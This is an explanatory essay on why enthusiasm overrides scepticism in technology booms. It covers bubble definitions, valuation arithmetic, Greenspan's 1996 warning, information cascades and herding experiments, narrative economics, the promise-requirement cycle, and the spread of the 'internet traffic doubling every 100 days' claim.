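# Why enthusiasm for new technologies overrides scepticism during booms, and how booms are judged afterwards

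## What are hype, booms and bubbles, and what exactly can a sceptic doubt?

A technology boom is a period in which investment in a new technology, and public attention to it, grow very fast. Britain had one in railways in the 1840s and one in bicycles in the 1890s. American investors put large sums into internet companies in the late 1990s, and artificial intelligence has been booming since 2022. Some people warned against each boom, at times with good arguments, but most of the investment went ahead. Economists, sociologists and historians have tried to explain why, and have checked which warnings came true. How a warning is judged depends largely on what the sceptic doubted. A sceptic can think that a technology will not work, that it will take longer than its promoters promise, or merely that its shares cost too much.

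### Hype, booms and bubbles

*Hype* began as American slang for swindling, and most people still use the word as an accusation. It is easier to work with a more neutral meaning, in which hype is promotional or excited claims about a technology's future that go beyond what anyone has yet shown. Such claims can still turn out to be true, as they did for anyone who announced in 1994 that most Americans would one day buy things through a computer.

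Calling something a *boom* does not pass judgement on it either, but calling it a *bubble* does. A bubble is a boom in which prices rise well above the assets' *fundamental value*, the economists' term for what an asset is worth given the income it can be expected to produce. Anyone who calls a boom a bubble therefore needs some idea of that value. For a share, the income is the dividends the company will pay over its lifetime, and distant dividends count for less than near ones because money in hand today can earn interest in the meantime.

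*Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, starts from a different definition, that of the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who in 1978 described a bubble as a fast, unsustainable price rise that ends in collapse. The word "unsustainable" is a problem because one event may raise demand for an asset and a later, unrelated event may lower it, without anything having been wrong with the original rise. Some steep rises also never reverse. Economists have therefore mostly come to define a bubble as a gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value. Under that definition, a bubble need not grow quickly or burst.

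The drawback of this neater definition is that nobody can observe fundamental value. To calculate a house's fundamental value, one would have to know what rent it will fetch in 20, 50 or 100 years. The Chicago article defends the concept by comparing it with potential output, the amount an economy would produce if prices adjusted freely. Central banks cannot observe potential output either, but they still find it useful when setting interest rates.

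Other economists doubt that "bubble" is a useful category. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the standard argument that informed traders sell an overpriced share until the price falls to what it is worth, so a lasting bubble would mean that thousands of profit-seekers were ignoring a profit. The Nobel laureate Eugene Fama objects that people who say "bubble" imply a predictable fall. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of definitions, found no clear one even within finance. Scheinkman, who believes in bubbles, concedes in *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* that almost every valuation looks wrong in hindsight and that bubbles tend to come with innovations whose value is uncertain at the time. Someone defending the prices can therefore usually argue that buyers paid a fair price given what they knew. Scheinkman thinks that defence is often unreasonable, but it is hard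 to refute.

There is also a theoretical argument against bubbles. Suppose that all traders have the same information and know the last day on which a share can change hands. On that day the only reason to buy is the dividends still to come, so nobody pays more than those are worth. Buyers on the previous day know this and will not overpay either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. As the Chicago article explains, the argument depends on traders sharing the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, a trader may sensibly pay more than she thinks a share is worth because she expects to sell it to someone more optimistic. *Bubbles*, a dictionary entry for economists (Brunnermeier 2008), includes this hope of resale in its definition of a bubble.

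Brunnermeier also describes an experiment that avoids the problem of unobservable value. In 1988 Smith, Suchanek and Williams let volunteers trade an asset that paid a random dividend in each of 15 rounds. Everyone knew the odds, so everyone could calculate the fundamental value, which started at 15 times the average dividend and fell by one average dividend per round. Prices still rose at first. This is good evidence that prices can diverge from a known value, but weaker evidence about stock exchanges, where the value is disputed.

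Economists still disagree about when to use the word "bubble", and in 2026 they came to opposite conclusions about the same AI shares. John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics said the AI stock bubble had already burst (Fortune, 2026). *The AI boom*, written for the European Central Bank (ECB) by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), accepted that AI was reshaping the economy but asked whether share prices were still at risk. It concluded that a correction could be severe whether the valuations were rational or speculative, according to InvestmentNews' *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026). A speech from the ECB's annual forum (ECB, 2026) argued that the boom did not so far look like a classic bubble, because profits had outrun even strong expectations and investors were still selling the shares of weaker software firms.

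### Why belief moves the price of a young technology

A simple formula, which finance textbooks call the Gordon growth model, accounts for much of the disagreement:

value = income / (required return − growth)

Income is what the asset will pay next year. The required return is the yearly gain investors demand for holding something so risky. Growth is the rate at which the income rises every year from then on. The formula comes from adding up all the future payments, each converted to its value in today's money. Each converted payment is a fixed fraction of the one before, (1 + growth) / (1 + required return), so the endless series has a finite sum as long as growth stays below the required return.

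Suppose an asset will pay 5 next year and investors require a return of 9%. If they expect the payment to grow by 4% a year indefinitely, the asset is worth 5 / (0.09 − 0.04) = 100. If they expect growth of 6.5%, it is worth 5 / (0.09 − 0.065) = 200, twice as much.

| | Growth of 4% | Growth of 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Value today | 100 | 200 |
| Income in year 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Income in year 2 | 5.20 | 5.33 |
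| Income in year 5 | 5.85 | 6.43 |
| Share of value from income after year 10 | 63% | 79% |

An optimist who pays 200 and a sceptic who would pay 100 expect the same income in the first year and nearly the same in the second. Even after five years their forecasts differ by only about a tenth, which an ordinary good or bad year could hide. Most of the value comes from income more than a decade away, about which neither has any evidence. This is why an exciting story can raise the price of a young technology so much, and why a company's early accounts seldom show who is right.

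Old businesses are less exposed to changes in expected growth. If expected growth goes from 1% to 2%, the same asset rises from about 63 to 71, whereas if growth goes from 6.5% to 7.5%, the asset rises from 200 to 333. A fall in the required return also raises the price, so prices can jump because interest rates fell or investors became less afraid of risk, even if nobody's view of the technology changed.

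The formula is crude. No company can outgrow the whole economy for ever, so analysts usually assume fast growth followed by slower growth. That makes the swings smaller, but their cause is the same.

### Doubting the technology, the pace or the price

Someone in the 1820s who believed that steam locomotives would never outrun a coach and horses doubted the *technology*. Someone in 1999 who agreed that people would buy their groceries online, but thought it would take twenty years rather than three, doubted the *pace*. An investor during the Railway Mania of the 1840s who rode the trains and expected lines to every large town, but thought the shares would never pay the dividends their promoters forecast, doubted the *price*.

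Each kind of doubt changes the numbers differently. If the technology fails, the income never arrives and the asset is worth nothing. If the technology works but all the income starts five years late, an asset worth 200 is worth about 130, so a doubt about pace alone can remove a third of the value. Someone who doubts the price may accept all the optimist's forecasts. At 6.5% growth the asset is worth 200, so a person who expects 6.5% still has reason to refuse it at 300, a price that makes sense only with growth of about 7.3%.

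Shareholders may also gain little from a successful technology because competitors can enter and push prices down, in which case most of the benefit goes to customers. If three companies build railway lines between the same two towns, passengers may get excellent trains while investors earn very little.

A sceptic can therefore be right about one thing and wrong about another. Someone who stayed out of internet shares in 1999 because they thought the internet was a fad avoided a heavy loss but was wrong about the technology.

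### Greenspan and "irrational exuberance"

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1987 to 2006, is a more complicated case. *The man who invented the Fed's magic trick just died* (Roytburg, 2026) describes his early bet that the internet boom was letting the economy grow faster than official projections allowed. Most economists disagreed, including his vice chair, Alan Blinder, but Greenspan was right about the technology and its pace. He kept interest rates low, inflation stayed contained, and the expansion was one of the strongest of modern times.

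Greenspan's (1996) doubts were about price. Near the end of *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, a speech given in Washington on 5 December 1996, he said that low inflation makes the future less uncertain, which lowers the extra return investors demand for risk and so raises share prices. In the formula, this is a fall in the required return, and it is a sound reason for prices to rise. He then asked his famous question, "But how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", so that a long slump follows, as in Japan? He did not answer. He added that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatened the wider economy, and noted that the 1987 crash had done the economy little damage.

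In private he had been blunter. At a Federal Reserve meeting on 24 September 1996, he said, "I recognise that there is a stock market bubble problem at this point", according to a transcript quoted in a hostile article by the World Socialist Web Site (2002). He guaranteed that the Fed could get rid of the bubble by raising margin requirements, the share of a purchase that investors must cover with their own money, though he was unsure of the consequences. Another governor, Lawrence Lindsey, went further and at one point urged the Fed to try openly to pop the bubble, according to Central Banking's *Minutes from 1996 Fed meetings bear out*.

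Greenspan's public question briefly interrupted the rally, according to the trade magazine Financial Advisor. How good his warning looks depends on the end date chosen. R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* tracks the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq, the share index heaviest in technology companies. The index stood at 1,392 when Greenspan spoke and 4,106 at the end of 1999, which made the warning look foolish. By September 2001 it had fallen back to its December 1996 level, and the warning looked rather good. According to the piece, the ideal time for the warning would have been the end of November 1998, two years after he gave it.

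According to Roytburg, Greenspan believed that markets corrected themselves and priced assets properly, and he never tried to restrain the speculation again after 1996. The standard Greenspan had set in the speech was harm to the wider economy. Roytburg thinks that, by this standard, the dot-com collapse proved him right but the housing collapse that followed proved him catastrophically wrong.

### What it means to override a doubt

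When people complain that enthusiasm overrode the sceptics, they may have any of three situations in mind.

The doubts may have gone *unheard*, either because nobody voiced them or because they never reached the people with money to invest. Roytburg reports that Greenspan's colleagues came to fear contradicting him, which Blinder compared to challenging Zeus on Olympus. Doubts that people keep to themselves out of fear leave little evidence.

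People may have *heard and rejected* the doubts. Investors knew about Alan Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech of December 1996; two days later the Los Angeles Times (1996) was explaining why he had slipped those words into an otherwise dull text. Rejecting a doubt is not always a mistake, since many doubts are unfounded.

Or people may have *accepted the doubt in private and not acted on it*, as Greenspan did in September 1996 and Hoare's Bank in London did in 1719–20. Brunnermeier, citing Temin and Voth, reports that the bank made money from South Sea Company shares as their price soared, while giving many signs that it thought them overvalued. Isaac Newton also tried this but did worse.

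An investor who dismisses a warning and one who believes it but hopes to sell in time will both buy, so prices alone cannot show whether investors rejected the warning or privately accepted it. Telling the two apart requires letters, minutes, surveys or trading records. The difference also matters for making warnings more effective, because louder warnings help if nobody heard the first ones but do nothing for a bank that already agrees.

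The people involved in booms are mainly investors, company executives, technical experts, journalists and analysts, who research companies for banks and brokers and recommend shares. An investor risks losing savings, an analyst a job, and an expert a research grant or a reputation. Economists study booms using models, prices and trading data, while historians use newspapers and account books. Sociologists look at how promises attract money and allies before there is a product to sell, and some argue that new technologies could hardly get started without hype. Economists more often treat hype as a mistake or a sales technique.

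## Why do well-informed people copy one another?

Doubts can go unheard even when nobody is afraid to voice them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently worked out how. In their models, people choose one after another, and each person sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence behind their choices. After a few choices, it becomes sensible to set aside one's own evidence and do what the others did. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Another explanation, *reputational herding*, is that a manager may follow the majority because being wrong alone would damage their career more than making the same mistake as everyone else.

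### A cascade, step by step

Suppose Anna, Boris, Clara and David each own a factory and decide in that order whether to buy a new machine. At the start, the machine is equally likely to be good or bad. Each owner runs a private trial that is right two times in three. They can see what earlier owners decided, but not the result of anyone else's trial. If the evidence is balanced, an owner follows their own trial.

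A good machine passes a trial two times in three and a bad one passes one time in three, so a pass doubles the odds that the machine is good, and a failure halves them. Anna has only her own trial to go on and buys if the machine passes, so Boris can work out her result from her decision. If she bought and the machine fails his trial, the two results cancel, the odds return to even, and he declines. If it passes, he buys. Either way, later owners can work out his result too.

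Now suppose that Anna and Boris both bought. Clara knows that the machine passed both their trials, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is good. It fails her own trial, which cuts the odds to 2 to 1, but it is still probably good, so she buys. She would also have bought if it had passed, and David knows this, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He therefore starts from the same 4 to 1 odds and buys regardless of his own result, as does everyone after him.

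This can easily go wrong. If the machine is bad, it passes both Anna's and Boris's trials with probability 1/9 and fails both with probability 4/9. If it passes one and fails the other, the results cancel, and Clara and David are in the same position as Anna and Boris were at the start. A cascade therefore settles on the wrong choice with probability (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9), or one time in five. After ten owners, the chance that no cascade has started is below 2%. More generally, if each trial is right with probability p, the chance that a cascade is correct is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

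Copying still serves each owner well, because one who ignored the others would be wrong one time in three. But if 101 owners had published their trial results, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. When a cascade settles on a bad machine, about two thirds of the later owners have seen it fail in their own trials, but nobody else sees those results. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review published in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2024, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues calculated that people who see only one another's choices get less than half of the possible gain from pooling their evidence, however good that evidence is.

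Other versions of the model give different numbers but follow the same logic. In the 1992 paper, a person facing a tie tosses a coin. Boris's purchase is then a less reliable guide to his trial, and the share of wrong cascades rises from one in five to two in seven. In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which gives any return. Some of them have a tip, which is either exactly right or worthless, and they cannot tell which. Since a near miss earns nothing, a person whose tip points to a different option may do best to copy an earlier choice exactly.

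A crowd can do worse when the first person to choose is slightly better informed than the rest. If Anna's trial were right 68% of the time and everyone else's 66.7%, Boris would follow her whatever his own trial showed, and so would all the others. The crowd would then rely on a single trial and be wrong 32% of the time instead of 20%. Boris would be slightly better off, but everyone from Clara onwards would be worse off. According to the 2021 review, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem.

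Cascades can also lead people to reject a new technology. Iowa farmers took nine years on average to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggest that a cascade of refusals may explain the delay. The review cites a study of kidney patients who turned down good transplants because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. So the model explains why people override private evidence, but gives no reason to expect that evidence to be usually sceptical.

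### What breaks a cascade

The odds stay at 4 to 1 however many owners buy after Boris. A thousand purchases provide no more evidence than the first two, so a cascade is much easier to break than you might expect from its size.

Suppose a magazine publishes a test, as reliable as one private trial, in which the machine fails. The odds drop to 2 to 1. If the next owner's own trial also fails, the odds return to even, and she follows her own result and declines. Owners' choices then reveal evidence from their trials again. In the coin-toss version, Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that even a test slightly less reliable than a single trial is enough to have this effect, because later owners cannot be sure that the machine passed Boris's trial.

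A broken cascade may start again, though. Buying resumes and becomes permanent in 7 cases out of 15 if the machine is bad, and in 14 out of 15 if it is good. One piece of bad news therefore does little lasting harm to a good product, and gives people roughly an even chance of abandoning a bad one. Repeated news makes a correct cascade more likely. For private signals that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that the 1,000th person has a 0.81 chance of being in a correct cascade without any public information, 0.86 with one release on average, and 0.98 with ten.

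They also describe a similar reversal in a New Mexico village. Hybrid seed yielded three times as much corn as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the new corn tasted worse.

Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can be enough to stop people copying. In an example from the 2021 review, there is a 5% chance that the better option changes after 100 people have chosen. The next person knows this and goes back to her own evidence. As a result, the crowd ends up reversing its choice more than 9% of the time, although the better option changes only 5% of the time.

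This fragility distinguishes cascades from other causes of conformity. When people conform because the group punishes dissenters, or because a product is more useful when others have it, each new follower strengthens the pattern. Real booms seem harder to stop than a pure cascade. Alan Greenspan, whose opinion carried as much weight as almost anyone's, publicly questioned share prices in December 1996, but this interrupted the rally only briefly. The example is limited because he raised a question and offered little new evidence, but it suggests that something besides inference from other people's choices kept prices up.

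### Wrong alone and wrong together

One possible explanation is that managers care about their reputation in the labour market. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that such managers may copy others' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This can be rational for the manager, but it wastes information from society's point of view.

Their argument depends on how onlookers judge managers' ability. Able managers tend to see the same truth, while the rest are misled in different ways. Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be able than two who disagree.

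A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which half, including the managers. The able ones all receive the same information, which is right three times in four. The others receive information that is no better than a coin toss. Ruth has already invested in a new technology, and Paul, whose own information is unfavourable, must decide whether to follow. Onlookers assume that each decision reflects the manager's own information. After seeing how the investment turns out, they revise their estimate of the probability that Paul is able, which began at 50%.

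| Onlookers' estimate that Paul is able | Investment succeeds | Investment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paul invested too | 64% | 50% |
| Paul stayed out | 17% | 50% |

If the investment fails, Paul gains nothing by having stayed out. He was right, but his disagreement with Ruth means that at least one of them was guessing, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. If the investment succeeds, staying out ruins his reputation. He therefore does best to invest, whatever he believes. This is true even if onlookers know that managers copy. They would then learn nothing when Paul followed Ruth and would leave their estimate at 50%, but staying out would still bring him no advantage.

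The assumption that able managers see the same thing is less important than Scharfstein and Stein thought. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a comment that, except in degenerate cases, reputational herding can arise in the same model without this assumption. A manager who wants to look well informed will tend to choose the option that already seems more likely to prove right, and a colleague's earlier investment helps determine which option that is.

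Public evidence ought to do less to stop this kind of copying than to stop a cascade. Clara bought because she thought the machine was probably good, so a bad test result could change her mind. Paul may already think the investment is poor. He needs protection in case he dissents and the investment does well for a while. In the late 1990s, fund managers who shunned internet shares lost clients while those shares were rising.

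### Copying in the laboratory

Researchers can seldom see real investors' private evidence, so most tests of these ideas take place in laboratories. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used nearly the same set-up as the factory example. They picked one of two urns at random, and six people in turn drew a ball from it privately and announced a guess about which urn it was. Each person earned $2 for a correct guess, and each draw pointed to the correct urn two times in three. In the main version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, and some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

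Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and observed substantial cascades in an added version that rewarded people for agreeing with others. This is about as close as laboratory experiments have come to reputational herding. It shows that people conform when they are paid to, but it doesn't test the other half of the theory, Scharfstein and Stein's claim that labour markets reward conformity.

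Cascades do form in the laboratory, but people copy less than the theory implies. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments and estimated from the results which choice would have paid best in each situation. When following others was the better choice, participants failed to do so in most cases. To be right as often as possible, they should have abandoned their own signal once it was more likely wrong than right, but on average they did so only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1.

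Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in that calculation. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and the participants knew it. Using the true figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they found that participants followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. Participants switched to following others when the odds in favour of doing so were about 1.6 to 1, and they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned in the situations where they should have followed. People do favour their own evidence, but the mistake is smaller and loses them less money than it first appeared.

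This weakens the theory as a description of individuals, but it also makes the theory's conclusion about crowds less gloomy. Clara faced odds of exactly 2 to 1 against her own trial, the point at which Weizsäcker's average participant was just about to abandon their own information. If owners in her position went by their own trials, a cascade would need a lead of three purchases instead of two. Provided that later owners knew this, the share of wrong cascades would fall from one in five to one in nine. Stubborn people do slightly worse themselves, but they help everyone after them because their choices still reveal what they know. The 2021 review makes the same point about overconfident entrepreneurs.

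Copying can still do harm when people misjudge how much evidence a crowd represents. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people chose in groups of four, and everyone in a group had seen the same earlier choices. Participants treated a group's four choices as if they were independent, and would have done better on average by ignoring everybody else. Similarly, when four companies announce similar projects in the same week after watching the same competitor, onlookers may count one piece of evidence four times.

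Agranov and colleagues' own experiment, with 606 participants, found more benefit in imitation. Most participants played in groups of eight, guessing over 20 rounds whether an urn held six red balls and four green or the reverse. Some saw every ball drawn by anyone in their group, while others also saw everyone's past guesses. Those who saw the guesses did better, although the guesses added no information that would have helped a perfect reasoner, and the researchers had reason to expect them to confuse people. Participants relied on other people's guesses mainly when the balls drawn were close to evenly split, which suggests that they were relying on other people's counting when counting was hardest.

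Larger groups did better when all the draws were visible, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four when participants could see only their own draws and other people's guesses. Cascade theory similarly implies that a bigger crowd adds little if people can see one another's decisions but not the reasons for them.

### When prices move

The machine cost every factory owner the same, however many had bought it before. But share prices rise as people buy, which is the main objection to using cascades to explain a stock market boom.

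Suppose a share will be worth 100 if a technology succeeds and nothing if it fails. Traders have private evidence as reliable as the factory trials. A dealer starts the price at 50 and, after each trade, resets it to the average value implied by the trades so far. After one purchase, the dealer infers that the buyer had favourable evidence and raises the price to 67. A second purchase raises it to 80. The next trader has unfavourable evidence and, like Clara, puts the odds of success at 2 to 1, so she values the share at 67. Clara would have bought, but this trader sells because the price is already 80. Everyone trades on their own evidence, so no cascade begins.

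Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky, who made this argument in 1998, also found the exception to it. Besides being unsure of the share's value, dealers may not know whether there has been any news or how well informed the buyers are. Suppose the traders know that there has been news, but the dealer thinks there is only an even chance of it. Without news, the share would stay worth 50 and people would buy or sell at random. Two purchases now raise the price only to about 66, because the dealer knows they may have been random. A trader with unfavourable evidence still values the share at 67, so she buys. Her purchase makes the dealer more confident that there is news, and the price rises to about 71. The next trader with unfavourable evidence then sells, ending the herd after one trade.

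Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested both situations on finance professionals. They asked each trader what she would do for every signal she might receive, which showed directly when someone would make the same trade whatever her signal. When prices adjusted fully, the professionals seldom herded, and some traded against the crowd, which the theory does not explain. When it was uncertain whether there had been news, herding became more common, though less than the theory implied, and trading against the crowd disappeared. In both versions some traders chose not to trade, which made prices less informative. In the review *Informational cascades in financial economics*, Romano similarly concludes that cascades are rare where prices adjust continuously, but that several kinds of uncertainty together permit herding and mispricing in the short run.

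A related objection is that the amount people choose to invest reveals how strong their evidence is, whereas a plain yes or no hides it. Chari and Kehoe (2002) responded to both this objection and the one about prices in *On the Robustness of Herds*. Both objections rest on early models that fix the order in which investors act. Chari and Kehoe showed that when investors can choose when to invest, herds can still occur even if prices move and investors choose how much to invest.

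Many of the decisions in a technology boom are also made outside the stock market. A hospital buying software pays much the same price however many other hospitals have bought it, and a university opening a new department faces no market price. Cascades are a more plausible explanation for these decisions than for trading in heavily traded shares. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) applied herding to the whole economy, starting from the historical pattern of massive investment in new technologies followed by a severe downturn.

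Herding in real markets is hard to measure because investors who read the same good news will buy together without copying anyone. Cipriani and Guarino pointed out in a 2015 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that researchers had long treated buying the same shares at the same time as herding. Trading records alone therefore tend to overstate copying.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, report that Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a herding experiment with language models in place of the finance professionals who first took part. The models followed their private signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for at most 9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% of the professionals'. But less copying does not necessarily make a market safer. Nagaraj and Lee's main worry is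 that trading agents built on the same underlying model share its faults, and so could make the same mistake at once without watching one another.

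## How does a story about a technology spread, and how does a promise become a plan?

People in an information cascade see what others chose but not why. In a real boom they also talk, and much of what they pass on is stories, such as the one about the student who got rich from a website. The economist Robert Shiller proposed studying such stories as possible causes of booms and slumps, and called the field *narrative economics*. In *Narrative Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Shiller (2017) defined a narrative as a simple story or easily expressed explanation that people want to repeat because it stirs other people's emotions or seems to serve their own interests. He expanded the address into a book in 2019.

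### Stories as epidemics

Shiller borrowed a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927 to describe infectious disease. It divides a population into people who have not heard the story, people who are telling it, and people who have heard it and stopped telling it. Each group is a share of the population, and the rate at which the share of tellers changes is

change in tellers = contagion × unaware × tellers − forgetting × tellers

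*Contagion* is the number of people one teller would win over in a week if the story were new to everyone they met. *Forgetting* is the rate at which tellers lose interest.

Suppose contagion is 0.4 a week and forgetting is 0.2. At first, each teller passes the story to an average of 0.4 new people a week and 20% of tellers stop telling it, so the number of tellers grows by about a fifth a week. Once half the population has heard the story, each teller reaches only 0.2 new people a week, because half the people they meet already know it. That is just enough to replace the tellers who stop, so the number of tellers peaks and then falls. If one person in 10,000 tells the story at the start, about 1% of people are telling it after 23 weeks, and 15% at the peak after 45 weeks. By the time the talk dies away, 80% have heard it.

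Small changes in contagion make a large difference, as these results for a forgetting rate of 0.2 show:

| Contagion | Share telling the story at the peak | Share who have heard it by the peak | Share who ever hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.4% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 33% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67% | 94% |

The equation has no term for whether the story is true. Shiller concluded that an idea's long-run influence reflects how contagious it was when it spread, and is not evidence that it was correct. This puts some doubts at a disadvantage, because "the internet changes everything" is easier to repeat in conversation than "these shares make sense only if profits grow by 7.3% a year for ever".

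The model also implies that talk about a technology can die out because tellers run out of new listeners, even if nobody has refuted the story. A sceptic therefore can't assume that the public has come to agree with her when the excitement fades. Shiller also cites Bartholomew's objection that people who stop spreading an idea may still remember it and act on it. For example, a company that has signed a ten-year construction contract will keep building after its directors stop talking about the technology.

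Shiller's main example is the Laffer curve, a diagram implying that a cut in very high tax rates can raise revenue. The argument was old, and it attracted little notice in 1974, when Arthur Laffer supposedly drew the curve on a restaurant napkin. Laffer could not remember doing so. The argument became popular in 1978, after the journalist Jude Wanniski published the napkin story. Newspaper mentions peaked in 1981 and then declined for years, roughly as in the model.

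### The trouble with measuring a story's effect

It is hard to separate the effects of a story from the effects of the events it describes. People talked more about the internet between 1995 and 1999 partly because more of them were using it. If investment rose at the same time, the talk may have caused the investment, the investment may have caused the talk, or the spread of the internet may have caused both. Shiller admitted that economists could not easily rule out that stories merely follow the economy. He also knew of no controlled experiment showing that changes in stories cause booms or slumps.

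The best evidence comes from events that should not affect financial beliefs. Shiller, Goetzmann and Kim surveyed institutional investors and wealthy Americans about the chance of a stock market crash. Respondents who had recently had an earthquake within 30 miles gave higher probabilities, although a local earthquake has almost no bearing on share prices. This suggests that vivid events and the talk about them can change people's financial beliefs. The survey does not show whether the change is large enough to move a market.

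Counting words in newspapers tracks only a few stories well. It works for "Laffer curve" because nearly everyone who writes the phrase means the same thing, but an article containing the word "internet" might praise the technology, mock it or give a website's address. Shiller also warned that a story, like a joke, depends on its delivery, which these counts don't measure.

### Why long shots look better than they are

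Even if every story in circulation is true, together they can mislead. Investors heard a great deal about Google and Facebook and little about the hundreds of start-ups that failed in the same years. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) models the effects of this imbalance, assuming that large successes are more noticeable than small successes or failures and that onlookers do not correct for this. Hirshleifer and Plotkin point out that a successful company stays visible because it continues to deal with customers and suppliers.

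Suppose a venture costs $1 million and has a 3% chance of returning $20 million and a 97% chance of returning nothing. The average return is $0.6 million, so it is a bad bet. If 1,000 companies try it, about 30 succeed and 970 fail. Suppose also that people hear of every success but only one failure in ten. They know of 30 successes and 97 failures, conclude that 24% of such ventures succeed, and expect $4.7 million back for every million spent.

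Collecting more of the same evidence does not help. After 10,000 attempts, onlookers would still put the success rate at 24%. One new piece of public evidence can break a cascade, but here a sceptic who points to one more failure changes the estimate very little. To correct it, she needs a count of all the ventures started.

In the model, companies decide one after another whether to adopt a risky project, using what they have heard about earlier ones. They reason sensibly from the evidence they have but forget that some is missing, so they become too optimistic. A boom in adoption follows, which may collapse or last forever. This is a theoretical result, so it doesn't show how much of any particular boom arose this way.

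### How a promise becomes a requirement

Economists mostly study how a story changes people's beliefs, while sociologists of expectations study how it changes what people have to do, whether or not they believe it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that engineers, companies and governments turn promises into requirements, a process later researchers call the *promise-requirement cycle*. The cycle begins with a broad promise that attracts interest. Funders, companies and regulators accept the promise and translate it into specific targets. The targets bring money and staff, and give the people working towards them some protection from critics. Those people then compare their results with the targets and strengthen, revise or abandon the promise, after which the cycle can start again.

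One of Van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television (HDTV), which promised a picture as sharp as a cinema film. In the 1970s NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, was developing a system with about twice as many lines as existing sets. Engineers gave carefully staged demonstrations, which *Is Seeing Believing?*, a history of HDTV standards, examines in detail. At this point the promise did not require anyone outside the laboratories to act.

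In 1986 Japan sought to have its high-definition television system adopted as the world standard. European governments blocked the proposal and backed a rival European system, and in 1987 the United States set up an advisory committee to choose its own standard. The debate was now about who would supply sharper pictures rather than whether viewers wanted them. Each side had budgets, prototypes and deadlines, which it could justify by pointing to the others.

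The Japanese and European systems sent pictures by analogue signal, but in 1990 an American company proposed an all-digital one. European governments gave up their system in 1993, keeping the promise of high-definition television but changing the technical requirement. Viewers eventually got it in digital form, years later than planned. A sceptic in 1986 would have been right to doubt the European plan but wrong to doubt the technology itself.

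The cycle also explains why a sceptic inside such a programme usually carries on. An engineer in a European laboratory in 1988, for example, might suspect that few people would pay for a sharper picture. But her managers would judge her on whether she delivered a working decoder by a certain date, not on whether people would buy it. If she persuaded her company to withdraw and the promise came true, its rivals would own the market. The promise would also fund research that she might value for other reasons. In another case Van Lente studied, a research project at the chemical company Akzo, expectations shaped the researchers' agenda and protected the project.

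### "Doubling every 100 days"

In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet networks and was owned by the telephone company WorldCom. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Yochi Dreazen of the Wall Street Journal (2002) traced its first formal appearance to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell.

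The claim gained authority the following April, when the US Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) stated it as fact in the introduction and credited it to UUNET only in the second chapter. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said". A month later, a columnist for The Newtown Bee, a Connecticut newspaper, wrote in *Internet Info for Real People* (1998) that this was the line from the report that had stuck.

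Douglas Galbi (2000), in *Growth in the "New Economy"*, noticed that the claim became broader and more authoritative the further it spread from its source. Galbi was an economist at the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, and one of his examples was a book by its former chairman, Reed Hundt. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at the telephone company AT&T, later collected O'Dell's own statements in a message that Frank Coluccio (2010) quoted in an online discussion of the episode.

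| When | Who | What they said was growing | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | O'Dell of UUNET, quoted by Inktomi | Network traffic | Doubling every 100 days |
| April 1998 | Department of Commerce | All internet traffic | Doubling every 100 days |
| 2000 | Hundt, writing about 1999 | Data traffic | Doubling every 90 days |
| May 2000 | O'Dell, in a talk at Stanford | The capacity of UUNET's network | Doubling every four months |
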